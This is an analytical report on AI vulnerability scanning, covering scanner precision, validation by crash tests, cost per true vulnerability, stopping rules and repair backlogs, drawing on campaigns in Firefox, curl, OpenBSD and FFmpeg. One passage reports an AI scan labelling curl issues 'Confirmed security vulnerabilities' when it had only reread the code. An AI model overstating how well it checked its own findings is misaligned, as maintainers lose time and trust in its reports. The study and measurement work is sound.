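Codex made 44 reports across all 24 projects, and 35 of them were true. Claude Code made 131, of which 28 were true. Codex used its tools about 32 times for each report, compared with 21 for Claude Code, and Li and colleagues think this extra checking helps explain its precision. Codex missed 38% of the known vulnerabilities, and it may also have made fewer false reports because it never opened some of the code.

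One weakness of the study is that Codex judged which reports were true, including its own. Li and colleagues checked 621 of its judgements by hand and agreed with 94%. Their sampling plan allowed up to five true and five false reports for each system and project, enough to include all 44 of Codex's reports. Bias towards its own reports is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap. They also ran each configuration only once, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

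#### What the false reports got wrong

Li and colleagues compiled a list of causes by reading 355 reports themselves, which took more than 150 hours. Codex then sorted all 5,896 false reports by main cause. In 63% of them, the system had misinterpreted what a particular piece of code does. IRIS, for instance, treated an ordinary Java operation that stores a value in a table as dangerous. Nearly a third of all false reports came from IRIS running on GPT-4, so the 63% partly reflects that one system's errors. For Claude Code, the share of such misinterpretations was 42%.

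In another 15% of the false reports, the system had not followed the code far enough. Claude Code reported a memory leak in the Linux kernel because a function could stop early without releasing memory it had reserved, but the function that called it released the memory, so there was no leak. In a further 9%, the system overlooked a safeguard, such as a check that removes dangerous characters from an input.

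Precision is calculated the same way whatever the pattern of errors, but the effort of reviewing false reports depends on how similar they are. CodeQL made 6,345 reports about gpac, a multimedia program, and 4,827 of them involved functions that CodeQL flagged because they might return an empty result. The project's programmers used these functions only where that could not happen. Those reports are 76% of the total, the same as the false share in the sample, so one convention that CodeQL missed may explain nearly all the false ones. A reviewer who spots the convention can dismiss thousands of reports together, while two hundred unrelated mistakes by a language model could take longer to check.

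### Automatic tests of truth

A second check starts from a much better base rate than the first. In the example scan, only 0.2% of the functions are vulnerable, but 7% of the 214 reports are true. A reviewer who accepts 90% of true reports and 5% of false ones would leave about 13 true and 10 false, for a precision of 56%. This assumes the reviewer doesn't make the same mistakes as the scanner. A test that almost never accepts a false report would remove nearly all of the ten remaining false reports.

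An agent can confirm a suspected memory error in C or C++ by running the program with AddressSanitizer, one of the sanitizers that fuzzers use. AddressSanitizer stops a program if it touches memory outside the block it should be using, or memory that it has already released. The agent writes an input to trigger the suspected error, and if AddressSanitizer stops the program, the error is real. Carlini and colleagues had seen no false positives after several hundred runs on FFmpeg with this method.

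In *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), Mozilla reports that its early experiments, in which GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 looked for vulnerabilities by reading risky code, produced too many false reports to be practical on a large scale. Mozilla later built a harness in which the agent writes and runs test cases, so that it can drop a suspicion it fails to reproduce. The models had also improved by then, and Mozilla credits both changes for the better results.

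The test lowers recall, because an agent may recognise a flaw but fail to trigger it. If the agent in the example can build a working input for 80% of the flaws it recognises, a harness that discards the rest will report about 11 vulnerabilities instead of 14.

The rules of the test also have to match a realistic attack. When the model looks for ways out of Firefox's sandbox, Mozilla lets it alter only the browser source code that runs inside the sandbox. An attacker who had already taken over that part of the browser could do the same. If the model could also alter code outside the sandbox, it could easily produce a crash that no attacker could cause.

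Logic and authorisation flaws rarely cause a crash, and there is often no equivalent of AddressSanitizer for detecting them. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that their near-perfect check does not cover these flaws. Pesoli and colleagues explain that judging them depends on facts specific to the application, such as who may take an action and which situations should never arise.

In May 2026, the maintainers of curl had to judge whether five reported vulnerabilities were real. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, writes on his blog, daniel.haxx.se, that a report from a Mythos scan listed them as "Confirmed security vulnerabilities". The model had confirmed them by rereading the source code. Stenberg and his colleagues spent several hours on the five and accepted one, of low severity. Another was an ordinary bug, and the other three described limitations that curl's documentation already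 explained. Rereading the code would not settle whether those three were vulnerabilities, because that depended on what curl's maintainers promise users.

The same scan listed about twenty bugs that it did not classify as vulnerabilities, and Stenberg found very few false reports among them. The model was apparently good at recognising defects in curl but much worse at judging which ones mattered for security. Five reports are too few for a reliable rate, and curl is an unusually well-tested program.

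### What counted as true in Firefox

Estimates of precision for the Firefox campaign of early 2026 differ widely. Claude Opus 4.6 examined nearly 6,000 C++ files, and Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 distinct reports. Carlini and colleagues write that all 112 were true positives, which they attribute to AddressSanitizer. Pesoli and colleagues divide the 22 vulnerabilities Mozilla accepted by the 112 reports and get a precision of 19.6%.

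The figures are compatible because Carlini and colleagues count real bugs, while Pesoli and colleagues count security flaws. The other 90 or so reports concerned problems that did not affect security, according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026). Each figure answers a different question:

| Question | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How often was a report about a real bug? | 112 of 112 reports | 100% |
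| How often was a report about a vulnerability? | 22 of 112 reports | 20% |
| How often was a report about a high-severity vulnerability? | 14 of 112 reports | 12.5% |
| How often was an accepted vulnerability of high severity? | 14 of 22 vulnerabilities | 64% |
| How many vulnerabilities did the search find for its size? | 22 in about 6,000 files | About 1 per 270 files |
| What share of Firefox's vulnerabilities did it find? | 22 of an unknown total | Unknown |

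For a security team, the 20% figure is usually the most useful because it counts only security flaws as vulnerabilities. At that rate, the team would read about five reports for each vulnerability. The 100% figure is still useful to the programmers, who can trust that each report describes something broken.

Counting the 90 other reports as the model's mistakes would be unfair. Anthropic's researchers at first validated each crash themselves, but Mozilla then encouraged them to send everything in bulk, even when they were unsure whether a crash affected security. A stricter policy would have raised precision but might have missed some vulnerabilities that looked harmless at first.

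Ordinary bugs are also much more common than vulnerabilities, so the base-rate problem recurs after the crash test. Even if AddressSanitizer confirms that every report describes a real bug, most of the reports may be irrelevant to security.

Mozilla generally rates a flaw as high severity based on the type of memory error that AddressSanitizer shows, and assumes that an attacker could exploit it with enough effort. It doesn't usually build an exploit to check. This is a sensible policy for deciding what to fix, but it means that the 14 high-severity flaws in Firefox haven't all been shown to be exploitable.

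The number of bugs covered by one CVE can also vary. Mozilla normally gives a separate CVE to each flaw that an outsider reports, but in Firefox 150 it grouped 316 bugs from its internal searches under three CVEs. Comparing the 22 CVEs from the first campaign with the CVE count for the later one would therefore wrongly suggest that the later search found much less.

Anthropic (2026) uses another standard on its public dashboard of flaws in open-source software. By 2 November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of its models' findings and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%. A finding counts as confirmed even if someone had already reported it or the maintainers are unlikely to fix it, for example because the code isn't normally reachable. The rate may not hold for all 37,966 candidates, because Anthropic prioritises findings that look critical or highly severe.

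### Agreement between runs as a filter

When no automatic test exists, a team might scan the code several times and keep only the reports that recur. Snyk's benchmark of repeated scans by five Claude configurations gives this some support. Tal and colleagues separated the findings that matched the results of Snyk's own scanner from those that did not.

| Number of runs in which a finding appeared | Matched Snyk's scanner | Extra reports |
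|---|---|---|
| At least one of five | 158 | 161 |
| All five | 134 (85%) | 22 (14%) |

Keeping only the findings that appeared in all five runs would raise the matched share from 50% to 86%, but would lose 24 matched findings. If the same rates applied to the 14 true and 200 false reports in the example scan, about 12 true and 27 false ones would remain. Precision would rise from 7% to about 30%, which would make the filter useful but much weaker than a crash test.

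The study recommends combining language models with scanners of the type that Snyk sells, but its benchmark probably makes the case for this look stronger than it is, because the reference findings come from Snyk's product. A report counts as extra if Snyk's scanner did not make it, even if it is correct. Tal and colleagues acknowledge the circularity and the possibility that some extra reports are right.

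The lenient scoring also applied only to matches. A match needed only the right type of flaw, but an extra report counted as a repeat of one from another run only if the type, file and line number all agreed. A model that pointed to line 40 in one run and line 42 in the next would therefore seem inconsistent on extra reports but not on matches.

Two of the extra reports show that agreement between runs doesn't prove a report is true. In all 25 runs, the models mistook the logging function for a database query and made a false report. They also reported a database vulnerability in another application in all 25 runs, but Tal and colleagues think this one is probably real and that Snyk's scanner missed it. If each configuration always gave the same line number, these two cases account for ten of the 22 extra reports that appeared in every run, five of them false and five probably true.

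Running a model repeatedly helps remove mistakes that vary by chance, but not a misunderstanding that the model repeats every time it reads the code. Misunderstandings of what code does were the largest cause of false reports in Li and colleagues' study. All five configurations in Snyk's test used Claude models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated systems.

Requiring agreement can also discard many true reports. This lost only 15% of the matched findings in Snyk's small applications, but in HoF-Bench, keeping only unanimous findings would have discarded 62% of the models' successes over four passes. It is safer to use agreement to decide which reports to check first, and to run an automatic test on one-off reports wherever the type of flaw allows it.

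## Cost per true vulnerability

Published prices for AI bug-finding often include only the cost of running the model, not the cost of checking false reports. Adding that cost can change which system looks cheapest.

### The formula

Pesoli and colleagues divide the cost of a campaign into stages. Write G for the cost of generating the reports, V for the cost of validating them, and D for the number of distinct true vulnerabilities among them. Then:

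cost per true vulnerability = (G + V) / D

G covers the cost of every run, including those that find nothing, and of the machines that build and run the software. Pesoli and colleagues price Claude Opus 4.6 at $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written. At those prices, a run that reads two million tokens and writes 100,000 costs $12.50. A thousand such runs cost $12,500, however many vulnerabilities they find.

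V is the number of reports multiplied by the cost of checking one, which depends on the hours it takes and the checker's pay. If no two true reports describe the same flaw, a campaign has 1/P reports for each true vulnerability, where P is its precision. Writing v for the cost of checking one report, the formula becomes:

cost per true vulnerability = G/D + v/P

Suppose the example scan of 10,000 functions costs $1 per function and each of its 214 reports costs $150 to check. Running the model costs $10,000, or $714 for each of the 14 true vulnerabilities. Checking the reports costs another $32,100, which raises the total to about $3,000 per true vulnerability.

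| Change to the example | Cost per true vulnerability |
|---|---|
| None | $3,007 |
| The model costs half as much | $2,650 |
| The scan makes half as many false reports | $1,936 |
| The false-alarm rate falls from 2% to 0.05% | $918 |
| The code contains 5 vulnerabilities instead of 20 | About $11,600 |

The scanner in the last row is as good as the one in the first, but the code has fewer flaws to find. The cost per true vulnerability is therefore comparable between two campaigns only if the code is similar, and a team that fixes what it finds should expect that cost to rise with each scan.

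Contrast Security's *The Hidden Cost of AI Security Scanners* gives an extreme example of cheap reports. A simple scan of a 1.8-million-line application with Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost $315 and produced 3,560 reports. At half an hour each and $72 an hour, checking them all would cost about $128,000, some 400 times as much as the scan. Contrast Security, which promotes monitoring running software as an alternative, estimated this cost without checking the reports, so it has no count of true vulnerabilities to divide by. It also estimated that a more careful scan, with a specialised agent for each type of flaw, would need much less checking but cost $43,000 to $107,000 in model fees. The total would be $65,000 to $150,000, so most of the saving on V would be spent on G.

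The Firefox campaign produced 112 reports and 22 accepted vulnerabilities. Pesoli and colleagues estimate that validation cost $255 to $2,545 per accepted vulnerability, assuming half an hour to two hours of work per report at $100 to $250 an hour. Anthropic has not published the campaign's model cost, but a cost of $5,000 to $20,000 would add $227 to $909 per vulnerability. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* puts the cost of finding a vulnerability worth acting on at a few thousand dollars, near the top of this range.

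Some buyers need more than a confirmed vulnerability. Proving that a flaw matters may require an exploit, and only some flaws turn out to be exploitable. Pesoli and colleagues add this cost, I, and count only the exploitable flaws in the denominator. For an accepted fix, they instead add R, the cost of preparing patches and tests, and T, the cost of the maintainers' triage and review:

cost per exploitable vulnerability = (G + V + I) / number of exploitable vulnerabilities

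cost per accepted fix = (G + V + R + T) / D

If the team in the example spends $1,000 testing the impact of each of the 14 vulnerabilities, and half prove exploitable, the total cost per exploitable vulnerability is about $8,000. If it instead spends $1,200 fixing each one, the total cost per accepted fix is about $4,200. Exploits can cost more than the $1,000 assumed here for testing. Anthropic spent about $4,000, including failed attempts, to get two Firefox exploits from Opus 4.6, and they worked only because the test version lacked some of the browser's defences.

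### The $50 run in the OpenBSD campaign

Mythos Preview found the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw in a run that cost under $50. Carlini and colleagues warn that this figure makes sense only with hindsight, because nobody could have known which run would succeed. The whole campaign took about a thousand runs and cost less than $20,000, or at most about $20 per run on average.

If each run costs c and has a chance p of finding a particular flaw, finding it takes 1/p runs on average, at an expected cost of c/p. Someone who looks back at only the successful run sees a cost of c, which leaves out the failed runs. At $20 a run, the expected cost is $200 if one run in ten finds the flaw and $200,000 if one in ten thousand does, but the successful run costs $20 in both cases.

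Charging the whole $20,000 to this one flaw would also be wrong, because the campaign produced "several dozen" other findings. Pesoli and colleagues take that to mean between 24 and 48:

$20,000 / 48 = $417, and $20,000 / 24 = $833

Since the campaign cost less than $20,000, the model cost per finding was below $833 if there were at least 24 findings, and below $417 if there were at least 48.

Neither figure is a bound on the cost per true vulnerability. Carlini and colleagues do not state how many of the findings were distinct, how many were security flaws or how long they took to check. If there were 36 findings, 18 of them distinct vulnerabilities, and each finding cost $300 to check, the cost per true vulnerability would be about $1,700.

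The cost per useful finding also depends on how severe a flaw must be to count. The OpenBSD flaw was the most critical one in the campaign, and a buyer with no use for the lesser findings would have paid up to $20,000 for it. One success is too little evidence to predict whether another $20,000 would find another flaw as severe.

The cost per vulnerability can also depend on when the vulnerabilities are counted. Carlini and colleagues spent roughly $10,000 on several hundred runs over FFmpeg. When they published, the maintainers had fixed three of the vulnerabilities found, and many others were still going through disclosure. That works out to about $3,300 per fixed vulnerability, a figure that should fall as the maintainers fix more.

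### The AI Cyber Challenge's $152

DARPA announced that teams in the AI Cyber Challenge spent about $152 on average per "competition task", and compared this with bug bounties of hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. Because a bounty pays for a reported vulnerability, the comparison could easily lead readers to take $152 as the cost of finding one.

In *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, Carney defines the figure as the cost of a "task success", which could be an input that proved a vulnerability, a patch, a correct verdict on a code analyser's warning, or a bundle linking these. One vulnerability could therefore produce several successes for each of seven teams.

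The teams spent $359,000 in total. They found 54 planted vulnerabilities and, by DARPA's count, 18 unplanted ones, which makes 72 distinct vulnerabilities at about $5,000 each. Zhang and colleagues count 25 unplanted vulnerabilities, which raises the total to 79 and lowers the cost to about $4,500 each.

Carney does not say which spending the $152 was calculated from. Using the whole $359,000 would mean about 2,360 successes, while using only the $82,000 that the teams spent on language models would mean about 540.

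The scores fit the smaller number better. Zhang and colleagues list the points that each team earned and the range of points for each kind of success. A proof earned two points if submitted immediately, falling gradually to one at the deadline. The seven teams earned 358 points for proofs, so between 179 and 358 proofs must have scored. Adding patches and verdicts, calculated the same way, and 91 correct bundles brings the total to between about 390 and 690 successes. The $152 therefore probably leaves out cloud computing, which was most of the bill. It could still include all the costs if DARPA counted duplicates, since one team's system sent more than 1,200 inputs for a single vulnerability.

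| Spending | Divided by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $82,000 on language models | About 540 task successes | $152 |
| $359,000 in total | 390 to 690 task successes | $520 to $920 |
| $359,000 in total | 79 distinct vulnerabilities | $4,500 |
| $359,000 in total | 72 distinct vulnerabilities | $5,000 |
| $359,000 in total | 54 patched vulnerabilities, planted or not | $6,600 |

The $5,000 figure overestimates what one system would spend to find a vulnerability, because seven teams searched the same code, often found the same flaws, and also spent money on patches. Team Atlanta earned 79.6 points for proofs worth at most two points each. If each vulnerability scored only once, the team proved at least 40 vulnerabilities. No team used up its budget, and Team Atlanta's was $135,000, so it spent less than $3,400 per vulnerability, including patches.

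These prices exclude the cost of the engineers who built the systems over two years. If a company spends $500,000 on a harness and uses it for ten campaigns, each campaign costs $50,000 more. The competition also needed little human validation, whereas logic flaws would have cost more to check.

### Comparing the prices of different systems

Semgrep's *3.5x more true positives* (2026) compares four ways of using a model to find vulnerabilities in open-source code. Two use a carefully tuned prompt. The third is Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning product. The fourth is Semgrep's own product, which uses conventional program analysis to list the places to examine and a model to assess them one at a time. Semgrep's price per true positive appears to cover only the scan. The last column below adds $150 for checking each report.

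| System | Precision | Recall | Price per true positive | With checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 with a tuned prompt | 71.4% | 12.6% | $0.77 | $211 |
| GPT-5.5 with a tuned prompt | 68.8% | 9.2% | $0.68 | $219 |
| Claude Security with Opus 4.8 | 63.6% | 12.2% | $72.55 | $308 |
| Semgrep's product with Opus 4.8 | 69.4% | 43.5% | $0.62 | $217 |

Semgrep emphasises that Claude Security costs over 100 times as much per true positive as its own product. When the cost of checking reports is included, the difference is about 40%. The difference is larger if checking is cheaper, but at the $36 per report that Contrast Security assumed, Claude Security would still cost only about two and a half times as much.

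The difference in recall matters more than the difference in cost. Including the cost of checking, the tuned Opus prompt is the cheapest of the four by a few dollars, but it misses 87% of the vulnerabilities.

Semgrep tested its own product, and its researchers decided which vulnerabilities the code contained. Their list may omit flaws that Semgrep's tools tend to miss, which would raise its recall. However, Semgrep also improved the competing prompts, which roughly doubled their recall and cut Semgrep's lead from seven or eight times to 3.5. There is some outside evidence that Claude Security is expensive. Contrast Security, which also has a competing product, paid $236 to scan a 50,000-line Java application with an earlier version and $3 for a simple scan with Sonnet 4.6.

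In *Antaeus*, Armillotta, Romandini and colleagues (2026) reported the cost of searching for logic flaws in 35 C and C++ projects, each with one known flaw that exposed information or allowed improper access. One flaw, in the virtualisation library libvirt, let a user with read-only access change a setting because a function lacked a check that similar functions had.

The Antaeus system first ranks functions by how relevant they look to security. For each high-ranking function, it gives the model the surrounding code and a summary of the whole project, and prompts it to identify sensitive operations and the conditions they must meet to be safe. It then drops any reported problem that applies to many similar operations in the project, since the pattern is probably how the project normally works. The comparison below includes an agent that explored each project freely and a model that read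 the selected functions one at a time without context. All three used Opus 4.7.

| System | Flaws found, of 35 | Total model cost | Model cost per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antaeus | 20 | $530 | $27 |
| Free-roaming agent | 5 | $290 | $58 |
| One function at a time | 9 | $40 | $4 |

Reading one function at a time has the lowest model cost per true vulnerability, but Armillotta and colleagues explain that it reaches only the most accessible flaws. A system that stops after finding the easiest flaw in each project will usually have a low cost per finding, because it avoids the expense of finding the difficult ones.

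Including validation reverses the ranking. Armillotta and colleagues count a flaw as found if any of three runs found it, but they give the average number of false reports per run. For a fair comparison, the flaws need to be an average per run too:

| System | Flaws found per run | False reports per run | Cost per flaw with $150 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antaeus | 17.3 | 1,732 | $15,200 |
| Free-roaming agent | 2.3 | 410 | $26,600 |
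| One function at a time | 7.3 | 2,009 | $41,200 |

The cheapest method becomes the most expensive once the cost of checking reports is included, and model fees are under 1% of every total. These totals are probably too high, because some of the "false" reports may describe real flaws that nobody has disclosed, and many bad reports can be dismissed with less than $150 of reviewer time. But the ranking stays the same as long as checking costs more than about $1.20 per report.

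### Average and marginal cost

Switching from checking one function at a time to using Antaeus adds $490 to the model bill and finds 11 more flaws, at about $45 for each additional flaw. This marginal cost is higher than Antaeus's average of $27 per flaw. A team deciding whether to keep searching needs the marginal cost, because it has already paid for the earlier finds.

Suppose the team in the example scans the same code twice more. The second scan finds two new vulnerabilities and the third finds one. Reviewers recognise the repeated reports, so they have only 102 new reports to check after the second scan and 51 after the third.

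| Scan | New true vulnerabilities | Cost of scan and checking | Cost per new vulnerability | Average so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 14 | $42,100 | $3,007 | $3,007 |
| Second | 2 | $25,300 | $12,650 | $4,213 |
| Third | 1 | $17,650 | $17,650 | $5,003 |

The average cost per true vulnerability rises slowly because it includes the cheap early finds. By the third scan, finding a new vulnerability costs more than three times the average.

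#### Exponential cost in fuzzing

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, studied how quickly new discoveries become more expensive. They ran two popular fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. They then rescaled the times in their records to calculate what a faster fuzzer would have found, rather than renting thousands of machines, and assumed that machines could share work without loss.

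Twice as many machines found the same flaws in half the time. Within a fixed time, though, each doubling of the machines added about the same number of new flaws. If going from one machine to two finds one more flaw, finding another takes four machines, and the one after that takes eight. Böhme and Falk imagine that Google no longer finds bugs with 25,000 machines, so it uses 100 times as many for a month and finds five critical ones. Once Google has fixed those, an attacker with the same fuzzer would need 250 million machines to find at most five more in a month.

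This pattern appears when flaws are spread evenly over orders of magnitude of difficulty, with as many that one input in a million triggers as one in ten million. A campaign of n inputs finds most flaws whose chance per input is above 1/n. Multiplying n by ten brings one more order of magnitude within reach, and with it the same number of flaws as the last tenfold increase. The total found is then roughly:

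flaws found = a + b ln n

Here a and b are constants that depend on the program and the fuzzer. The next input finds about b/n new flaws on average. If each input costs c, finding the next flaw costs about cn/b. Since cn is the total spent so far, the cost of finding the next flaw rises in proportion to it.

*Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) uses a more general model, in which the discovery rate falls as a power α of time. The larger α is, the faster new vulnerabilities become harder to find. When α is 1, the total number found grows logarithmically, as Böhme and Falk found. Below 1 it grows faster, and above 1 it levels off. In the paper's scenarios, simple fuzzers find almost nothing new after a few months, while more creative methods are still finding vulnerabilities ten years later. These differences are assumed rather than measured, but they show why changing the method could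 be worth more than extra runs.

*UltraFuzz* (2020) disputes part of the fuzzing result. In its experiments, running well-coordinated fuzzers on several machines increased their speed by a larger factor than the number of machines. That would make each discovery cheaper, but the number of machines needed would still grow exponentially. If k machines did the work of k^1.2, each new flaw would require 1.8 times as many machines as the last, instead of twice as many.

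#### Repeated AI scans

Repeated AI scans seem to follow a similar curve over a short range. A logarithmic curve would add the same number of reported locations with each doubling of runs. In the ten identical scans of Pillow, going from one run to two added about 32 locations, and going from five to ten added about 34. This pace can't continue for long, because two more doublings would exceed the total of about 302 locations that Wu and colleagues estimated the scanner could report.

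The Pillow figures count unchecked reports, which can keep increasing even when the number of true vulnerabilities found does not. Contrast Security scanned its smaller application three times with Sonnet 4.6, and about half of the distinct reports appeared in only one scan. A fourth scan would probably be worthwhile if those reports were true, but if they were mostly random mistakes, it would mainly add more reports to check.

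HoF-Bench avoids this problem because the flaws it contains are known. On average, one pass found 68% of the flaws that four passes found. The other three passes made up three-quarters of the scanning cost and added the remaining 32%, so each flaw they added cost about six times as much as one from the first pass. Four passes are too few to show whether this rise is exponential.

### When to stop searching

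A team should pay for another run as long as the loss it expects to avoid is greater than the cost. Suppose the next run costs c and should find Δ new true vulnerabilities on average. It will also produce k new reports that cost v each to check. Fixing a vulnerability costs f and avoids an expected loss of L. The run is worth its cost if:

Δ × L > c + kv + Δ × f

Dividing by Δ gives the stopping rule:

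continue while L > (c + kv)/Δ + f

The right side is the marginal cost of finding and fixing the next vulnerability. L is the chance that somebody would otherwise exploit the vulnerability, multiplied by the damage.

Pesoli and colleagues cite a finding by the security company VulnCheck that only about 1% of 2025's CVEs were confirmed to have been exploited by the end of that year. If an attack would cost the company in the example $1.5 million, a 1% chance of exploitation makes L $15,000. Including a $1,200 fix, each vulnerability costs $13,850 in the second scan and $18,850 in the third, so the second scan is worth running but the third is not. A team that compared L with the $5,000 average would wrongly run the third scan.

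The 1% figure is only a starting point. It covers attacks anywhere in the world, so it may be too high for one company's copy of the software, but it is probably too low for a severe flaw in a system exposed to the internet. The damage may also fall on others, so a browser maker that counts only its own losses will stop looking for flaws sooner than its users would want.

Δ is harder to estimate, and the best evidence is the number of confirmed new vulnerabilities in recent runs. A few empty runs are not enough to justify stopping. Even ten empty runs in a row are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a 26% chance of success on the next run. At $1,000 per run, excluding the cost of checking, the next vulnerability might cost as little as $3,900.

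The rule also applies to each method separately. When another run of one model is no longer worth its cost, a different model or a harness that chooses other targets may still find vulnerabilities cheaply, as the mixture of inexpensive models in HoF-Bench suggests.

Fuzzing researchers have tested similar decisions. *Raise or Check?* (Kato, Shirai and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier method called Green Fuzzing, which stops when the fuzzer is reaching little new code and the remaining code looks unlikely to be vulnerable. It ended 24-hour campaigns 6 to 12 hours early and missed less than half a bug on average.

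Kato and colleagues used 968 past vulnerabilities to simulate ways of allocating extra fuzzing sessions. Finding a vulnerability took about 92 extra sessions when the number of sessions depended on a model's predictions of the risk of each day's code changes, and about 172 under a rule of thumb that ignored those predictions. Using the predictions therefore nearly halved the extra sessions needed per vulnerability, even though they were far from perfect.

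### What a campaign report needs to disclose

Pesoli and colleagues propose a list of fields that every report on an AI vulnerability campaign should include. The table groups most of these fields by the calculation they are used in, and adds the code and scope of the search.

| Information | Calculation that needs it |
|---|---|
| Code version, scope of the search and types of flaw sought | Comparison with other campaigns |
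| Number of runs and the cost of failed ones | Expected cost of a find, without hindsight |
| Total cost of models, computing and tools | G |
| Engineering work on the harness | Fixed cost to share among campaigns |
| Reports before and after removing duplicates, and the number sent to maintainers | V and precision |
| Distinct true vulnerabilities and the test that confirmed them | D |
| Severity and exploitability | Cost per serious or exploitable vulnerability |
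| Hours spent on validation, proof of impact and maintainers' review | V, I and T |
| State of patches and tests | Cost per accepted fix |
| Time to the first useful finding | Cost of getting started on unfamiliar code |

To apply the stopping rule, a reader also needs the number of new true vulnerabilities found in each successive run, which Pesoli and colleagues do not include in their list. Without it, the reader can calculate the average cost but not the marginal cost.

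The most damaging omission in the campaigns and tests above is the number of hours validation took. Carlini and colleagues, Semgrep, and Armillotta and colleagues all leave it out, so every total here that includes human checking depends on an assumed price per report. A team can replace that assumption cheaply by timing its own reviewers on a random sample of a few dozen reports before it pays for a full scan.

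## Throughput from scan to fix

A low cost per vulnerability helps little if fixes take years. A team can buy a thousand extra model runs in an afternoon, but hiring and training people to review and repair the code takes far longer. The number of vulnerabilities it fixes in a month may therefore depend little on how many its models find.

### The slowest stage

A vulnerability passes through five stages between the scan and the user's computer. Throughput at each stage is the number of distinct true vulnerabilities that leave it per week.

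| Stage | What leaves the stage | Usual limit |
|---|---|---|
| Scan | Correct reports of new vulnerabilities | Budget for models and computing |
| Confirm | Vulnerabilities that have passed a stated test | Reviewers and test machines |
| Report | Vulnerabilities that the maintainers know about | People to write and send reports |
| Fix | Vulnerabilities with an accepted patch | Maintainers' time |
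| Release | Fixes in a version that users can install | Testing and the release schedule |

Stages can be compared only if they are measured in the same unit. Reviewers who check 200 reports a week at 7% precision confirm 14 vulnerabilities a week. If precision doubles, the same reviewers confirm 28.

No stage can pass on more than it receives, so in the long run the slowest stage sets the rate for the whole process. A team that can find 100 vulnerabilities a week, confirm 60 and fix 30 will deliver 30 fixes a week. Doubling its fixing capacity would raise that to 60, but doubling it again would add nothing, because the team can confirm only 60 vulnerabilities a week.

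The release schedule often delays fixes without lowering the rate at which they ship. If a company ships every four weeks, a finished fix waits two weeks on average, but one release can carry 30 fixes or 300.

### Backlog and waiting time

Suppose a scanner sends maintainers 100 true findings a week, and they fix 30 a week in order of arrival. The backlog grows by 70 a week and reaches 700 after ten weeks. A vulnerability reported at that point waits about 23 weeks (700/30) before maintainers get to it.

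If a new model doubles the solve rate and the number of true findings also doubles (a generous assumption, because tasks differ so much in difficulty), most of the additional findings wait in the queue.

| After ten weeks | Original rates | Twice the findings | Twice the fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities found | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Vulnerabilities fixed | 300 | 300 | 600 |
| Fixes per week | 30 | 30 | 60 |
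| Backlog | 700 | 1,700 | 400 |
| Wait for a new finding | 23 weeks | 57 weeks | 7 weeks |

Even with twice as many findings, the maintainers still fix only 30 flaws a week. Doubling the findings could still help if they fix the worst flaws first. If a fifth of the findings are severe, the original scanner finds 20 severe flaws a week, and the maintainers spend their other ten fixes on lesser ones. The better scanner finds 40, so all 30 fixes go to severe flaws, but ten severe flaws are now added to the backlog each week.

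Average repair times can hide a growing queue. In the original example, the 300 vulnerabilities fixed in the first ten weeks waited 3.5 weeks on average, because they arrived first. A manager who looked only at completed repairs would expect the next report to wait about a month, but it would wait more than five months.

Waits can also become long when the maintainers are barely keeping up. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models a team that patches vulnerabilities one at a time in order of discovery. If vulnerabilities arrive at random at an average rate γ, and the team can patch them at an average rate μ, the average time from discovery to finished patch is 1/(μ − γ). If the team can patch 30 a week, this average is less than a day when 20 arrive each week, one week when 29 arrive and ten weeks when 29.9 arrive. If γ equals or exceeds μ, the queue grows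 without limit.

Real repair times vary more than this model allows. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,410 vulnerabilities from 260 open-source projects between 2016 and 2024. Very long delays were much more common than the model's exponential distribution would predict. A project should therefore report how many vulnerabilities are still open and how old they are, as well as its average repair time.

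### Checking hypotheses within a run

An agent has a similar bottleneck within a single run. In *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 300 trajectories (step-by-step records of runs) in which the model Qwen3.8-Flash searched OSS-Fuzz projects for vulnerabilities. A second AI agent labelled the time spent on each step as either forming a hypothesis about a possible flaw or checking one. Checking includes tracing data through the code, running the program and building an input that triggers the flaw.

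Checking one hypothesis took 11.1 times as long as forming one, and checking used 73.8% of the budget. In an average run, the agent formed 32 hypotheses and began checking 24 of them. It abandoned 63% of those checks, which left about nine per run.

If these averages can be combined, forming all 32 hypotheses took about 9% of a run. A model that formed them twice as fast would save enough time for one or two more checks. Halving the time each check takes would let the agent begin checking all 32 and have time left over.

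Some of the abandoned hypotheses were presumably wrong and rightly dropped, so the 63% is not the share of real flaws that the agent missed. The split between forming and checking hypotheses may also differ for other models.

### BUGSTONE-E2E's queue in FreeBSD

Wu and colleagues ran BUGSTONE-E2E, their scanner for repeats of old mistakes, on 14 projects and give counts for every stage. FreeBSD accounts for most of the reports.

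| Stage | FreeBSD | All 14 projects |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates left after simple checks | 76,843 | 173,724 |
| Reports from the language model | 2,189 | 2,933 |
| Reports that reached runtime checking | 1,485 | 2,125 |
| Reports with runtime evidence, such as a crash | 459 | 644 |
| Reports with a working proof of concept | 40 | 224 |
| Confirmed exploitable | 16 | 62 |

Most of these drops happened because the system rejected a candidate or could not find stronger evidence for it, but the drop from 2,189 to 1,485 happened because 704 FreeBSD reports were still waiting for a test. Those reports made up 87% of the 808 waiting across all 14 projects.

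The queue formed because the language model can judge many candidates in parallel, while the runtime tests run one at a time. The system restores the test environment after each test so that one doesn't affect the next. A faster model would only lengthen the queue, though extra copies of the test environment might shorten it.

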